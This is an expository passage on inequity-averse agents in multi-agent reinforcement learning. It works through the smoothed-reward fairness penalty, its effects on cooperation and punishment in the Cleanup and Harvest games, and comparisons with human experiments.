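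$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + 0.05 \cdot \frac{u(x) - u(\mu)}{\sigma} \cdot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The mean moves towards the draw if the draw did better, and away from it if the draw did worse. A similar rule widens or narrows the curve.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer with $\beta = 0.7$ learned to give half, as the theory predicts. With $\beta = 0.3$, the proposer kept everything when the responder could not refuse. When the responder could refuse, the proposer left 27.7 units on average, against a predicted minimum of 27.3. De Jong and colleagues also tried a bargaining game, in which all players state their demands at once and get nothing if the demands add up to more than the total. Two agents learned to ask for about 48 units each. Both games worked with up to 100 agents after the researchers cut the learning rate to a tenth.

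These results test the learning algorithm more than they test fairness, because the utility had already fixed what the agents should do. Utility drops to zero at the point where someone refuses, and near that point the original rule could push the mean request as low as minus one million. Two agents using this rule never kept a valid bargain through all 10,000 rounds. A modified rule limited the size of each adjustment and, when both of an agent's requests had earned nothing, treated the lower one as better. Even with these changes, the agents all learned to ask for nothing unless they started from a division that nobody would refuse.

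The learning method was one reason for keeping to small games. It belongs to a family of algorithms called learning automata, which researchers first developed for single-state problems, where the same choice comes up every time. An automaton that learns one number cannot learn to clean when the river is dirty and eat when apples are plentiful.

The other reason was that the economic model of inequity aversion does not explicitly explain how fair behaviour develops when people meet repeatedly, as de Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck acknowledged in *Fairness in multi-agent systems* (2008). De Jong's *Extended Thesis Abstract for Doctoral Mentoring Program* (2008) therefore used it for one-shot interactions and a separate model, based on reciprocity and reputation, for repeated ones. Hughes and colleagues instead kept inequity aversion and changed what the agents compare.

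### From payoffs to recent earnings

Applying the Fehr–Schmidt formula to the rewards of each time step in a Markov game fails because agents seldom earn their rewards on the same step. Suppose no two agents ever eat at the same moment. Then every apple puts the eater 1 ahead of everyone else for one step, so the formula subtracts $\beta$ from the eater's utility and $\alpha/(N-1)$ from each other agent's. These amounts are the same whether the eater has had ten apples more than the others or ten fewer, so the penalties don't depend on how equally the apples have been shared.

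Comparing totals at the end of the episode would restore the original meaning, but would also bring back the credit assignment problem. An agent would receive one penalty at step 1,000 and have to work out which of its earlier actions caused it.

Hughes and colleagues chose something in between. They give each agent $j$ a smoothed reward $e_j$, which the program updates at every step:

$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

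Here $r_j^t$ is the extrinsic reward that agent $j$ earns at step $t$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\lambda$ is another number that the designer picks. Eating an apple adds 1 to the agent's smoothed reward, and that contribution falls to $\gamma\lambda$ after one step, $(\gamma\lambda)^2$ after two, and so on. The mathematics comes from eligibility traces, which keep a fading record of recent events in reinforcement learning so that later rewards can be credited to them. The smoothed reward uses the same method to keep a fading record of the rewards an agent has earned.

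Each agent then learns from a subjective reward, in which smoothed rewards take the place of payoffs in the two penalties:

$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \frac{\alpha_i}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_j^t - e_i^t, 0) - \frac{\beta_i}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_i^t - e_j^t, 0)$$

In the last term of the paper's equation, both smoothed rewards mistakenly carry the subscript $j$, so an agent's own earnings drop out of the comparison. The version in the conference proceedings has the same mistake. The form above is clearly the intended one, because it matches the one-shot utility, which the paper prints correctly. The theoretical argument in the supplement also swaps the letters, using $\alpha$ for the aversion to being ahead and $\beta$ for the aversion to being behind.

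A small example shows the effect of the smoothing. Suppose two agents share a tree that yields an apple every five steps, and $\gamma\lambda = 0.9$. If they alternate, each eats once every ten steps. If the first is greedy, it eats twice in that time and the second gets nothing. The table shows how far the second agent is behind, summed over ten steps.

| Comparison | Agents alternate | One agent takes everything |
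|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 1 | 2 |
| Smoothed rewards | 2.6 | 20 |

Under the step-by-step comparison, an exploited agent's penalty for being behind is only twice that of an agent that gets its fair share, while under the smoothed comparison it is nearly eight times as large. A slower fade would widen this gap, but each apple would then affect the penalties for longer, making it harder for an agent to connect a penalty with the action that caused it.

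Smoothing also changes what counts as unequal, because these agents compare recent earnings, whereas Fehr and Schmidt's players compare final totals. With $\gamma\lambda = 0.9$, an agent that took a hundred apples early in the episode but has eaten nothing for the past hundred steps counts as almost equal to a neighbour that has never eaten. Conversely, two agents that finish with equal totals will have incurred penalties during the episode if they took long turns. The rotations that Nowé and colleagues' agents learned would therefore count as unfair unless the turns were short. The sequential reward is a new model of fairness over time, so the experimental evidence for the one-shot utility does not necessarily apply to it.

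### One training step

Each of the five agents is still an independent learner, with its own network and its own subjective reward. Training repeats the following steps:

1. **Observe.** Each agent receives its usual view of the map, together with the current smoothed reward of every player.
2. **Act.** Its policy gives a probability for each of the 8 to 10 available actions, and the agent draws one.
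3. **Collect rewards.** The game carries out all five actions and pays each agent its extrinsic reward.
4. **Update the smoothed rewards.** The program multiplies each agent's old value by $\gamma\lambda$ and adds the new reward.
5. **Compute the penalties.** The program compares the smoothed rewards and subtracts the two penalties from each agent's extrinsic reward.
6. **Learn.** After up to $k$ steps, the algorithm calculates the advantage from the subjective rewards and adjusts the policy and the value estimate.

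The agents need to see the smoothed rewards because the penalties depend on them. Two moments in the game can look identical on the map but have very different penalties if one agent has just eaten five apples in the first and none in the second. Without the smoothed rewards as input, the critic could not distinguish these moments, and its forecasts would be poor.

The critic now predicts subjective reward, including future inequity penalties. Collective return excludes these penalties, so a group can raise it only by collecting more apples or losing less to fines.

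### What an apple costs

Hughes and colleagues report separate experiments for agents averse to being ahead and agents averse to being behind. They tried a range of weights and got their strongest results with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$. Both values look odd next to human estimates. The meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi puts the average person at about 0.47 for $\alpha$ and 0.33 for $\beta$, so the agents would seem to have ten times as much envy as people and a seventh of the guilt.

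The comparison is misleading because the two models charge for inequality at different rates. A player in a one-shot game pays for a gap once. An agent in a Markov game pays at every step until the gap has faded. Suppose all five agents are level, one of them eats an apple, and nobody eats for some time afterwards. The eater is 1 ahead of everyone and pays $\beta$. With $\gamma\lambda = 0.9$, its lead is 0.9 at the next step, then 0.81, and it pays in proportion each time. The total, as a matter of arithmetic, is

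$$\beta\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots) = \frac{\beta}{1 - 0.9} = 10\beta$$

At the paper's $\beta$ of 0.05, the total penalty for eating the apple is half the reward from it, so the apple is still worth eating. At 0.6, the value that Fehr and Schmidt gave to their most guilt-prone people, the penalty is six times the reward, and an agent would do better to leave the apple alone even if nobody else ever ate it. Discounting lowers these penalties slightly because their later parts count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, the multiplier is about 9.2 instead of 10.

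The multiplier depends heavily on how slowly the smoothed reward fades:

| $\gamma\lambda$ | Multiplier | Cost of an apple at $\beta = 0.05$ | Cost of an apple at $\beta = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 1 | 12 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 5 | 60 |

The value of 0.9 is only an illustration, because neither the paper nor its supplement gives the $\gamma$ or $\lambda$ that Hughes and colleagues used. Their $\beta$ corresponds to a one-shot weight of about 0.5 if $\gamma\lambda$ was 0.9, which is ordinary for a person, but to a weight of about 5 if it was 0.99, far above the limit of 1 that Fehr and Schmidt considered plausible. The omission is serious because anyone repeating the experiments has to guess these values, and the guess determines whether an agent that is already level with the others gains or loses by eating an apple.

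The same multiplier applies to $\alpha$. With $\gamma\lambda = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 5$, an agent that watches one of its four neighbours eat an apple loses 12.5 apples' worth of reward before the gap fades. Its one-shot weight would be about 50, compared with 4 for the most envious people in the 1999 table. Whatever the missing value was, the multiplier is at least 1 for any fading memory of past earnings, so an $\alpha$ of 5 is equivalent to a one-shot weight of at least 5. The effect of $\beta$ could be anywhere from negligible to extreme.

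Even with the right multiplier, the conversion would be rough. It assumes that nothing else changes a lead while it fades, but in a busy orchard other agents eat too, so the lead may close sooner. An agent that is behind when it eats incurs no guilt penalty, and its envy penalty shrinks. The published weights are best read as settings that worked in two games, not as measurements of how fair-minded the agents are.

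### Why the penalty changes what is best

Designers often add terms to a reward only to help an agent learn faster, without wishing to change what it ends up doing. Potential-based reward shaping is the standard way to do this. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds this bonus to the reward at each step:

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

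In the discounted sum of the bonuses, each potential between the first and last states appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last potentials remain. If the final potential is zero, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$ for every policy. The agent cannot affect this amount, so the policy that was best before is still the best.

Inequity aversion does not cancel in this way. A version with a potential equal to $-\beta$ times an agent's lead would cancel. An agent that ate an apple would then lose about 0.05 in reward when it pulled ahead and regain the same amount as its lead faded. Under the actual formula with $\gamma\lambda = 0.9$, it loses 0.5 in total and regains none of it.

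Potential-based shaping guarantees that the best policy stays the same, which would defeat the purpose in a social dilemma. If the others are cleaning the river, a selfish agent does best to stay in the orchard, and potential-based shaping could only help it learn this sooner. The fairness penalty changes the game itself, much as it turned the four-player public-goods game into a Stag Hunt. However, it doesn't guarantee that the agents will collect more apples. If the penalty's weight is large enough, they would all prefer that nobody gets any apples over an unequal split.

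In their supplement, Hughes and colleagues argue that the penalty can make cooperation pay even in the short run. Suppose that over the next few steps a cooperator earns $c$ and a defector earns the larger amount $d$, and that a share $p$ of a large group cooperates. A defector is then ahead of the group's average by $p(d-c)$. If $b$ is the defector's aversion to being ahead, its utility is

$$d - b\,p\,(d - c)$$

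Cooperators also earn less than the average, but the argument leaves out envy at this stage, so a cooperator's utility is still $c$. Cooperating is better only when $bp$ is greater than 1. The supplement requires only that the weight $b$ be positive, which is not enough. Since $p$ cannot exceed 1, $b$ has to be above 1, which Fehr and Schmidt ruled out. In a game with many steps, however, the effective weight is $\beta$ times the multiplier. With $\beta = 0.05$, this product exceeds 1 if $\gamma\lambda$ is above 0.95, so whether the argument applies to the agents in the paper depends on values the paper leaves out.

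A weaker penalty could still help, because it narrows the gap in reward between defecting and cooperating, and an agent that can foresee part of the long-run benefit may need only a small extra incentive to cooperate. Hughes and colleagues put more weight on this second effect, describing inequity aversion as an "early warning system" that penalises an agent as soon as it acts greedily instead of hundreds of steps later when the apples run out. The formula has both effects at once, so if a group of these agents cooperates, it may be because the penalty helped them discover that cooperation was already in their interest, or because the penalty put it in their interest. The improvement in collective return alone is not enough to tell which.

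### What the formula takes for granted

Each agent must know what every other agent earns at every step. The program that runs the game has this information and can pass it to the agents. In the public-goods experiments, people also learned one another's contributions or earnings from the experimenter. Drivers, traders or robots built by different firms would usually have to estimate what others earn.

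The formula also assumes that rewards are on a common scale. An apple is worth 1 to every agent in Cleanup and Harvest, so subtracting one smoothed reward from another makes sense. If one agent's reward were measured in apples and another's in kilometres travelled, the difference would be meaningless. The formula makes no allowance for agents that need or deserve more than others. De Jong and colleagues had already found that people take such differences into account. When told that the other player in an ultimatum game was ten times poorer, many of their 160 survey respondents offered more than half, which the Fehr–Schmidt utility cannot explain. Later researchers have proposed remedies for both hidden and unequal rewards.

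The designer has to choose both the weights and how many agents in the group have them. Hughes and colleagues list among their method's limitations that the make-up of the population has to be tuned for each game. They add that their agents respond to outcomes and not to predictions, which is known to cause problems where luck plays a large part. For example, an agent that happens to be standing beside a new apple receives the same penalty for eating it as one that has stripped a whole patch to get ahead.

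## Aversion to being ahead: contributing to a public good

In Cleanup, an agent averse to being ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning the river, which helps the others get apples. A selfish agent has no such incentive to help them.

### How the penalty leads to cleaning

At the start of an episode no agent has eaten, so none is ahead and none receives a penalty. Guilt therefore gives no agent a reason to be the first to clean. But early in training the agents act almost at random, and some of them happen to hit the waste with the cleaning beam, so apples begin to grow.

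Suppose one agent stays in the field and eats four apples in quick succession while the others eat nothing. Its smoothed reward climbs to nearly 4, and theirs stay at 0. With $\beta = 0.05$, the agent is penalized from the step when it eats the first apple, and the penalty soon reaches almost 0.2 per step. If $\gamma\lambda = 0.9$, the penalties eventually cancel about half the reward from the apples.

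The free-rider now benefits when the others eat. Each apple another agent eats reduces the free-rider's lead over that agent by 1, which lowers its penalty by a total of $10 \times 0.05 / 4 = 0.125$ units over the following steps. Eating another apple itself is worth a net 0.5. It therefore gains by cleaning the river if the others eat more than four extra apples for each one it gives up. This is easy to achieve while the river is dirty, because hardly any apples grow unless someone cleans it.

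The agent learns this by trial and error. It sometimes happens to clean after eating. Apples then appear, the others eat them, and the agent's penalties are smaller than its critic predicted. The advantage is therefore positive, so the next update makes cleaning more probable. Hughes and colleagues argue that the agent will find this solution quickly, because cleaning is the fastest way to reduce the penalty. The agent could also stop eating and wait for its lead to fade, but at these values the reward from each apple is still larger than the guilt penalty it causes.

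The penalty for eating is immediate, but the relief from cleaning comes only after apples have grown and other agents have found them. Smoothed rewards also don't include apples that are still to come. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) point out in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* that an agent that has just cleaned the river looks worse off than the rest, although it may soon eat too. They add an estimate of future reward to the smoothed reward, and in their tests inequity aversion worked best with this addition.

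### Two cleaners in a group of five

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents that were all averse to being ahead and compared them with groups of five selfish actor-critic agents. During training, they tracked collective return, equality, and contribution to the public good (the number of waste squares the agents cleaned). The selfish groups never reached a good outcome. In the groups averse to being ahead, two of the five agents consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the collective return was high. No agent had to be fined to make it clean, so the group did not lose reward to punishment.

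The inequity aversion paper plots these results as curves and gives no final scores in its text. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), a later paper that Hughes and Leibo also worked on, reports a collective reward of 275 for the inequity-averse agents in Cleanup. The later paper's own selfish agents, trained with the same type of algorithm, scored 89. The threefold difference is only a rough guide, since the two scores come from separate experiments with separate tuning.

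The equality curve is harder to interpret, and Hughes and colleagues draw no conclusion from it. If two cleaners ate nothing and the other three shared the apples evenly, equality would still be 0.6. A selfish group in which everyone earns almost nothing can score higher by chance. Who gets the apples in Cleanup is still worth checking, because a high collective return can hide a very unequal split. When Jaques and colleagues trained agents to value the whole group's reward, they found no solution with a collective return above 20 in which every agent earned something.

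It is uncertain how far the result generalises, since Hughes and colleagues picked the weight that worked best. One conference reviewer wrote that the experiments seemed cherry-picked and did not show a general benefit beyond selected games and settings. The reviewer raised the score after the authors replied, mainly because the method could be applied to many problems. That is a good reason to publish the method, but it doesn't resolve the objection about the settings.

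### Delaying the penalty

To test whether guilt acts as an early warning, Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty. The agents were still averse to being ahead, but this aversion no longer helped them in Cleanup.

Delaying the penalty made it harder for the agent to learn what had caused it. By the time a late penalty arrives, a free-rider may have stopped eating apples and be walking towards the river. The algorithm then attributes the penalty to the walk as well as to the eating, and the agent may even learn to avoid the river. The size of the penalty cannot explain the difference by itself, because discounting makes a late penalty only slightly smaller than a prompt one, so the agent would have had almost as much reason to avoid it.

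This is good evidence that the penalty has to be prompt. It does not show whether the penalty made cooperation in the agents' interest or helped them discover that it already was, because a delay would make learning harder in both cases. A better test would be to train agents with the penalty, remove it, and continue training. If cleaning was in their own interest all along, they should keep cleaning.

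### The tipping point

In the supplement's short-run model, cooperators earn $c$ and defectors the larger amount $d$. When a share $p$ of the group cooperates, guilt with weight $b$ lowers a defector's utility to $d - b\,p\,(d-c)$. When nobody cooperates, a defector has nobody to feel guilty about and keeps the full $d$. Each additional cooperator lowers the defector's utility by the same amount, until it reaches $c$ at

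$$p = \frac{1}{b}$$

This share is a tipping point. Below it, defecting gives a higher payoff, so cooperators switch to defecting, which lowers the share further. Above it, cooperating gives a higher payoff, so defectors switch to cooperating. As in the Stag Hunt, the group can settle at full cooperation or full defection, depending on where it starts. If $b$ is 1 or less, the tipping point lies at or beyond full cooperation, and the group can only move towards defection.

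For five agents, comparing a defector with the other four, as the Fehr–Schmidt formula does, is more accurate. If $\ell$ of those four cooperate, cooperating is better when $\ell > 4/b$. Whether this condition holds depends heavily on the missing value of $\gamma\lambda$, which sets the effective weight $b$. The table uses $\beta = 0.05$ and leaves out discounting.

| $\gamma\lambda$ | Effective weight $b$ | Other cooperators needed | Selfish agents the group can carry |
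|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | cooperating never pays more | – |
| 0.96 | 1.25 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.97 | 1.67 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.98 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

A weight above 1 is a demanding requirement. In Fehr and Schmidt's public-goods game with a return of 0.4, a weight just over 0.6 was enough if everyone else contributed. The requirements differ because a guilty agent refrains from defecting when its weight exceeds the gain from defecting divided by the resulting lead. In the public-goods game, a defector gained 12 tokens and ended 20 ahead, which gives 0.6. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) derives a matching threshold on guilt for the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, $(T-R)/(T-S)$. With the payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, this is only 0.25.

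In the supplement's model, both the gain and the lead are $d - c$, so their ratio is 1. Cooperation has a cost but benefits nobody, because the model covers too short a period for the benefits to arrive. Over a period long enough for cleaning to produce apples, a free-rider's lead is larger relative to what it gains by staying in the field, so a $b$ below 1 can be enough. The requirement that $b$ exceed 1 is therefore best treated as a worst case for Cleanup.

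The model also treats $c$ and $d$ as constants, which makes a defector's utility linear in the number of cooperators. A reviewer of the paper by Hughes and colleagues reasonably asked why it should be linear. Apples in Cleanup depend on the state of the river, and the first cleaner does much more good than the fifth. Waste appears on an average of one square every two steps, so a few agents may be able to keep up with it and leave the others little to clean.

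That would help explain why the trained groups settled on two regular cleaners, when the model predicts that a group with a tipping point should end with everyone cooperating or everyone defecting. A split like this is more typical of Chicken, where each player does best by choosing the opposite of the other's choice. Jaques and colleagues read the 2018 Schelling diagrams as showing that even exploited cooperators earn more than they would if everyone defected. If this applies to a lone cleaner in Cleanup, then cleaning is worthwhile when nobody else does it. Selfish agents could then sustain a division of labour once they had found it, and guilt would be needed mainly to help them find it.

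If cleaners could keep going for selfish reasons, as this explanation assumes, two agents averse to being ahead should be enough to feed three selfish ones. But Hughes and colleagues report that the method works only when a large proportion of the group has this aversion, which fits the tipping-point explanation much better. The published results don't settle the question, and both effects may well have been at work.

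### Why guilty agents are easy to exploit

A selfish agent defects however many others cooperate, so selfish agents limit the number of cooperators and can keep it below the tipping point. In a group of five with $b = 1.25$, each guilty agent cooperates only if all four others do, so a single selfish agent makes everyone defect. In a large group where a share $s$ is selfish, cooperation can survive only if $1 - s$ is greater than $1/b$.

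A higher weight keeps guilty agents cooperating when more of the others defect, which also makes them easier to exploit. With $b = 5$, two guilty agents will keep cooperating while three selfish agents benefit without contributing. Each selfish agent earns $d$ and incurs no penalty, and the two cooperators earn $c$.

Guilty agents do nothing about free-riding because, with $\alpha = 0$, they incur no penalty when others earn more and so gain nothing by fining a free-rider. Their guilt depends only on what others have earned, not on whether they have worked. If an idle agent has few apples, a guilty agent that is ahead of it has the same incentive to help as if the idle agent had spent the last hundred steps working at the river.

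However, a guilty agent that has fallen behind all its neighbours incurs no penalty, so its subjective reward comes only from its own apples and it has the same incentives as a selfish agent. This is another reason why a few guilty agents cannot rescue a selfish group. The selfish agents eat most of the apples, so the guilty ones fall behind and their guilt disappears while the group still needs someone to clean.

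Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable" and cite the need for a uniformly guilty population as evidence. They also ran a simpler two-player game in which one agent started with all the apples and could press a button to send those it had not eaten to the other agent. Pressing the button could only reduce the first agent's extrinsic reward. Selfish agents did not press it, as the theory predicts, but agents averse to being ahead pressed it significantly more often.

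Whether this matters depends on who controls the group. Another reviewer of the paper by Hughes and colleagues asked what the agents were for. A designer who controls every agent could reward them all for the group's success, and a designer who controls only some would be putting easily exploited agents in a group with agents they don't control. If the aim was to study how such preferences evolve, the reviewer wanted to see what each type earns in mixed groups, since evolution would favour whichever type earned more. Hughes and colleagues give good reasons for rejecting a common reward, but the risk of exploitation remains a serious practical objection to building agents with guilt alone.

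### Why aversion to being behind does not clean the river

In Cleanup, Hughes and colleagues also trained agents averse to being behind and found no improvement in cooperation. Such an agent falls behind the others when it leaves the field to clean, and is then penalized for every apple its work lets them eat. With $\alpha = 5$, the penalty is at least 1.25 units per apple, even if past rewards fade immediately. This is more than the agent gets from eating an apple itself.

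An envious agent can close the gap more quickly by returning to the orchard to eat or by fining an agent that is ahead, though neither removes any waste. Fines can make free-riding less attractive, but an agent fined in the orchard still has to discover that cleaning would help. Hughes and colleagues accept that punishment may encourage agents to explore new behaviour, but point out that it does not directly make cleaning more attractive. Punishment has a better chance of working in Harvest, because an agent that runs away from a punisher also stops eating the apples there.

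The order in which agents learn may also matter. The supplement argues that policing can emerge only if agents learn to defect before they learn to cooperate, because there must be defectors to punish. It argues that they do so in Harvest but not in Cleanup, where agents have to clean before there is anything to eat.

### Why aversion to being ahead does little in Harvest

In Harvest, agents learn to take apples before they learn to leave any, because they can eat from the first step without doing anything for the group. This makes guilt less effective. By the supplement's reasoning, such a group starts below the tipping point, with too few cooperators for a defector to feel guilty about. Even when all five agents were averse to being ahead, Hughes and colleagues saw only a small improvement over selfish agents in collective return, apples eaten and sustainability.

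The penalty is also a poor measure of the harm an agent does there. Eating the last apple in a patch does far more damage than eating one of many, but the guilt penalty is the same if the agent's lead over the others is the same. Five agents that strip the orchard at equal speed incur no penalty, because nobody is ahead.

Restraint also doesn't reduce an agent's guilt as quickly as cleaning can. Leaving an apple on the tree helps the others only if they find it or if it helps new apples grow, which takes time. Hughes and colleagues describe guilt in Harvest as a noisy signal because its connection with sustainable behaviour depends on the exact arrangement of the apples, which is always changing. When an agent spares an apple, its penalty may shrink, stay the same or grow, depending on what its neighbours do next.

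## Aversion to being behind: punishing overuse of a shared resource

In Harvest, an agent that spares an apple often sees a neighbour eat it. If the agent is averse to being behind, its subjective reward drops immediately, long before apples become scarce, and sparing more apples makes the drop worse. The agent can catch up by eating faster, which speeds the orchard's collapse, or it can use the fining beam to reduce the leader's reward. Aversion to being behind gives an agent no reason to eat less itself, but the agents it fines learn to avoid what they were doing when they were fined. Hughes and colleagues call this the indirect mechanism of inequity aversion.

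A two-player game in the paper's supplement isolates the aversion to being behind. The players are in separate rooms, and the left room starts with twice as many apples as the right. The player on the right has a button that removes every apple the other has not yet collected. Pressing it earns nothing, and selfish agents left it alone, but agents averse to being behind pressed it. This only destroyed food, since the game has no shared resource to protect and nobody to deter.

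### When a fine pays

With five agents, $\alpha = 5$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma\lambda = 0.9$, the formula implies that each apple by which one rival leads reduces an envious agent's reward by a total of 12.5 units before the lead fades.

Suppose one rival is $L$ apples ahead and the other three agents are level with the envious one. A hit takes 50 from the rival, which wipes out any likely lead and saves the shooter $12.5L$. The shot costs 1 directly. It also lowers the shooter's own smoothed reward by 1, which leaves it 1 behind each of the three bystanders and costs another $3 \times 12.5 = 37.5$. Firing pays if

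$$12.5L > 1 + 37.5$$

so the rival has to be more than about 3.1 apples ahead. Nearly all of the cost is envy of the bystanders. A shooter that was already at least 1 ahead of them would pay only the direct cost, and a lead of a tenth of an apple would be enough to make it fire.

The missing value of $\gamma\lambda$ matters a lot for guilt but hardly changes this threshold. It scales the envy on both sides, so the threshold stays between 3 and 3.8 apples. The value does change how much faster than the envious agent a rival must eat to get that far ahead. The rival needs about one extra apple every three steps if $\gamma\lambda = 0.9$, but only one every 33 steps if $\gamma\lambda = 0.99$.

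The size of the fine matters far more. A hit in Harvest takes fifty times as much from the target as from the shooter, whereas many experiments with people use a ratio of three to one. If the beam took only 3 units from the target, a shot would bring the rival just 2 units closer and save the shooter 25, less than the 38.5 it loses by firing. The envious agent would then never fire, however far ahead the rival was. Under Fehr and Schmidt's condition for credible punishment, a lone enforcer in a group of five likewise needs a fine more than four times what the enforcer loses by imposing it, however large the enforcer's $\alpha$.

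### One enforcer among five

An envious agent first punishes by accident. Early in training, it fires the beam at random and sometimes hits a rival that is ahead. The hit removes its penalty for being behind that rival, so it becomes more likely to fire in similar situations. The rival, having lost reward, becomes less likely to repeat what it did just before the hit. Hughes and colleagues add that agents also have to learn to overeat. They do it poorly at first, and the few extra apples may not make up for the trouble, so early punishment can stop the habit before it becomes profitable.

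In the 2018 experiments, groups with agents averse to being behind ate more apples than selfish groups, had a higher collective return and harvested more sustainably. The improvement was much larger than with aversion to being ahead. One agent in five averse to being behind was enough, although aversion to being ahead works in Cleanup only when most of the group has it. Hughes and colleagues plotted these results as curves and gave no numbers in the text. The success depends on the set-up, since inequity-averse agents collapsed in a 2026 re-test of Harvest.

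Punishment cancelled much of the benefit. A group's loss to punishment is the number of apples it eats minus its collective return. Hughes and colleagues call this loss "huge" and the cooperation "grossly inefficient". Each hit removes 51 units of reward in all. A spot with three or more apples nearby regrows its apple in 20 steps on average, so it can supply about 50 apples in an episode of 1,000 steps. A single hit therefore removes about as much reward as one such spot can produce in a whole episode, and it benefits the group only if it prevents a larger loss.

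Fehr and Schmidt's selfish players avoid this waste because they foresee the punishment and contribute from the start. Learning agents can't foresee fines, so they learn about them by being fined. Because their policies are always partly random, they also sometimes return to the behaviour that gets them fined.

*When Punishment Pays* describes a dilemma in punishment itself. Everyone gains from a well-policed group, but each member would rather leave the policing to someone else. The paper notes that these second-order free-riders should in theory drive out those who punish. In Harvest, envy avoids this problem by making the shot worthwhile to the shooter. The enforcer still gives up extrinsic reward each time it hits, and the four agents that never fire share the apples it saves.

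Hughes and colleagues repeated the delay test in Harvest, this time delaying the penalty for being behind. The agents did not learn to police effectively, and they lost their advantage in apples eaten. The fine still reached its target immediately, so the delay must have interfered mainly with what the enforcer learned. By the time a late penalty arrives, the greedy agent may have moved on and another may be standing in front of the beam. The relief from a well-aimed shot also comes late, when the shooter is doing something else.

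### A stable mixture

The supplement's short-run model of punishment keeps the payoffs $c$ and $d$ and the share of cooperators $p$ from its model of guilt. The group's average is $(1-p)(d-c)$ above what a cooperator earns. The model assumes that this gap drives the punishment. Cooperators lose $w_C$ times the gap, through envy and stray fines, and defectors lose a larger multiple, $w_D$, because they are the main targets:

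$$\text{cooperator: } c - w_C(1-p)(d-c) \qquad \text{defector: } d - w_D(1-p)(d-c)$$

Let $b = w_D - w_C$ be the difference between the two weights. Cooperating pays more when $b(1-p) > 1$, or

$$p < 1 - \frac{1}{b}$$

The supplement's only condition is that $w_D$ be larger than $w_C$. As with guilt, this condition is not enough, because nobody cooperates unless $b$ is above 1.

The inequality points the opposite way from the one for guilt. In the table's middle column, $b$ is the weight on being ahead, and in the right-hand column it is the difference in punishment.

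| $b$ | Guilt: cooperating pays if cooperators are above | Punishment: cooperating pays if cooperators are below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 80% | 20% |
| 1.67 | 60% | 40% |
| 2.5 | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 20% | 80% |

Under punishment, the group settles at the threshold, whereas under guilt the threshold is a tipping point. When cooperators are scarce, defectors earn far more than they do and are punished heavily, so some defectors switch to cooperating. When cooperators are common, the average is close to what cooperators earn, so punishment is light and some cooperators start to defect. The group therefore ends up at the same mixture wherever it begins, which suits Harvest, where agents first learn to overeat.

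At the stable mixture, both types receive $c - (w_C/b)(d-c)$. This is less than a cooperator would earn without envy or fines, so over a few steps the policing makes the group poorer. Any gain must come from the apples that policing saves, which the short-run model leaves out.

The model also predicts that some defectors always remain, because it compares cooperators with the group's average. The agents in the experiment, however, compare themselves with each rival separately, so the threshold of 3.1 apples is the same whether one rival is ahead or all four are. An enforcer therefore has as much reason to fine the last defector as the first.

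### Who gets fined?

The derivation assumes that fines fall mainly on defectors. Hughes and colleagues give two reasons why they might. One is that avoiding an enforcer in Harvest may itself be cooperative. An agent that keeps away from the trees near an enforcer does leave apples to regrow, but this explains why fines save apples, not why they would fall more heavily on defectors. Fining agents indiscriminately would also leave fewer of them harvesting. Perolat and colleagues' selfish agents had preserved their apples in roughly this way, by shooting one another out of the game.

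The other reason is that enforcers avoid hitting each other for fear of retaliation. That cannot explain the most striking result, in which only one of the five agents was averse to being behind, so there were no other enforcers for it to avoid hitting.

Envy, like guilt, depends on who is ahead rather than on who is depleting the resource. An agent that feeds quickly in a dense patch, but always leaves enough to regrow, can build up a lead and be fined for it, while one that has found little food can strip a patch without giving the others a reason to fine it. A large lead is probably a fair sign of overeating when all five agents have the same abilities, but it is much less reliable when some agents can earn more than others.

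Retaliation is also less orderly than the supplement suggests. By the same arithmetic, an envious agent that has just lost 50 units is about 50 behind each of the other four, and these gaps will reduce its reward by roughly 2,500 units in total as they fade. It can avoid about 570 of this loss by fining any one of the four. The formula does not take into account who fired, so fining an agent that has never used the beam helps as much as fining the shooter. Several envious agents in one group could therefore end up repeatedly fining each other, whereas selfish agents gain nothing by firing back. A lone enforcer may work well partly because nobody else in the group has a motive to punish.

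Hughes and colleagues show that envy preserved apples in Harvest, but the claim that it did so by singling out defectors is still an assumption. Logging every hit, along with what the target had eaten and where in the steps before it, would test this directly, but they report no such data.

### How people punish

People will pay to punish free-riders even when they cannot benefit from it. In *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), Fehr and Gächter formed new groups after every round of a public-goods game, so nobody met the same person twice. If a punished free-rider began to contribute, only the members of later groups could benefit, not the punisher. Cooperation flourished when players could punish each other and broke down when they could not. Punishment was expensive, as it was in Harvest, and average earnings were usually lower in the rounds that allowed it.

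Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to negative emotions towards defectors, which seem to involve more than a dislike of having less. Under Fehr and Schmidt's condition, a lone enforcer in a group of four will punish only if the fine is more than three times what it costs the enforcer. At the usual ratio of exactly three to one, envious people who expected to punish alone would therefore never do so. People who do punish at that ratio must either expect others to punish too or have another motive, such as anger at being exploited.

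People sometimes punish others who aren't free-riding. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds. Each player had 20 tokens per round, and one token spent on punishment took three from the target. They define antisocial punishment as punishing someone who contributed as much as the punisher or more. It occurred in every city, and in some it was as harsh as the punishment of free-riders.

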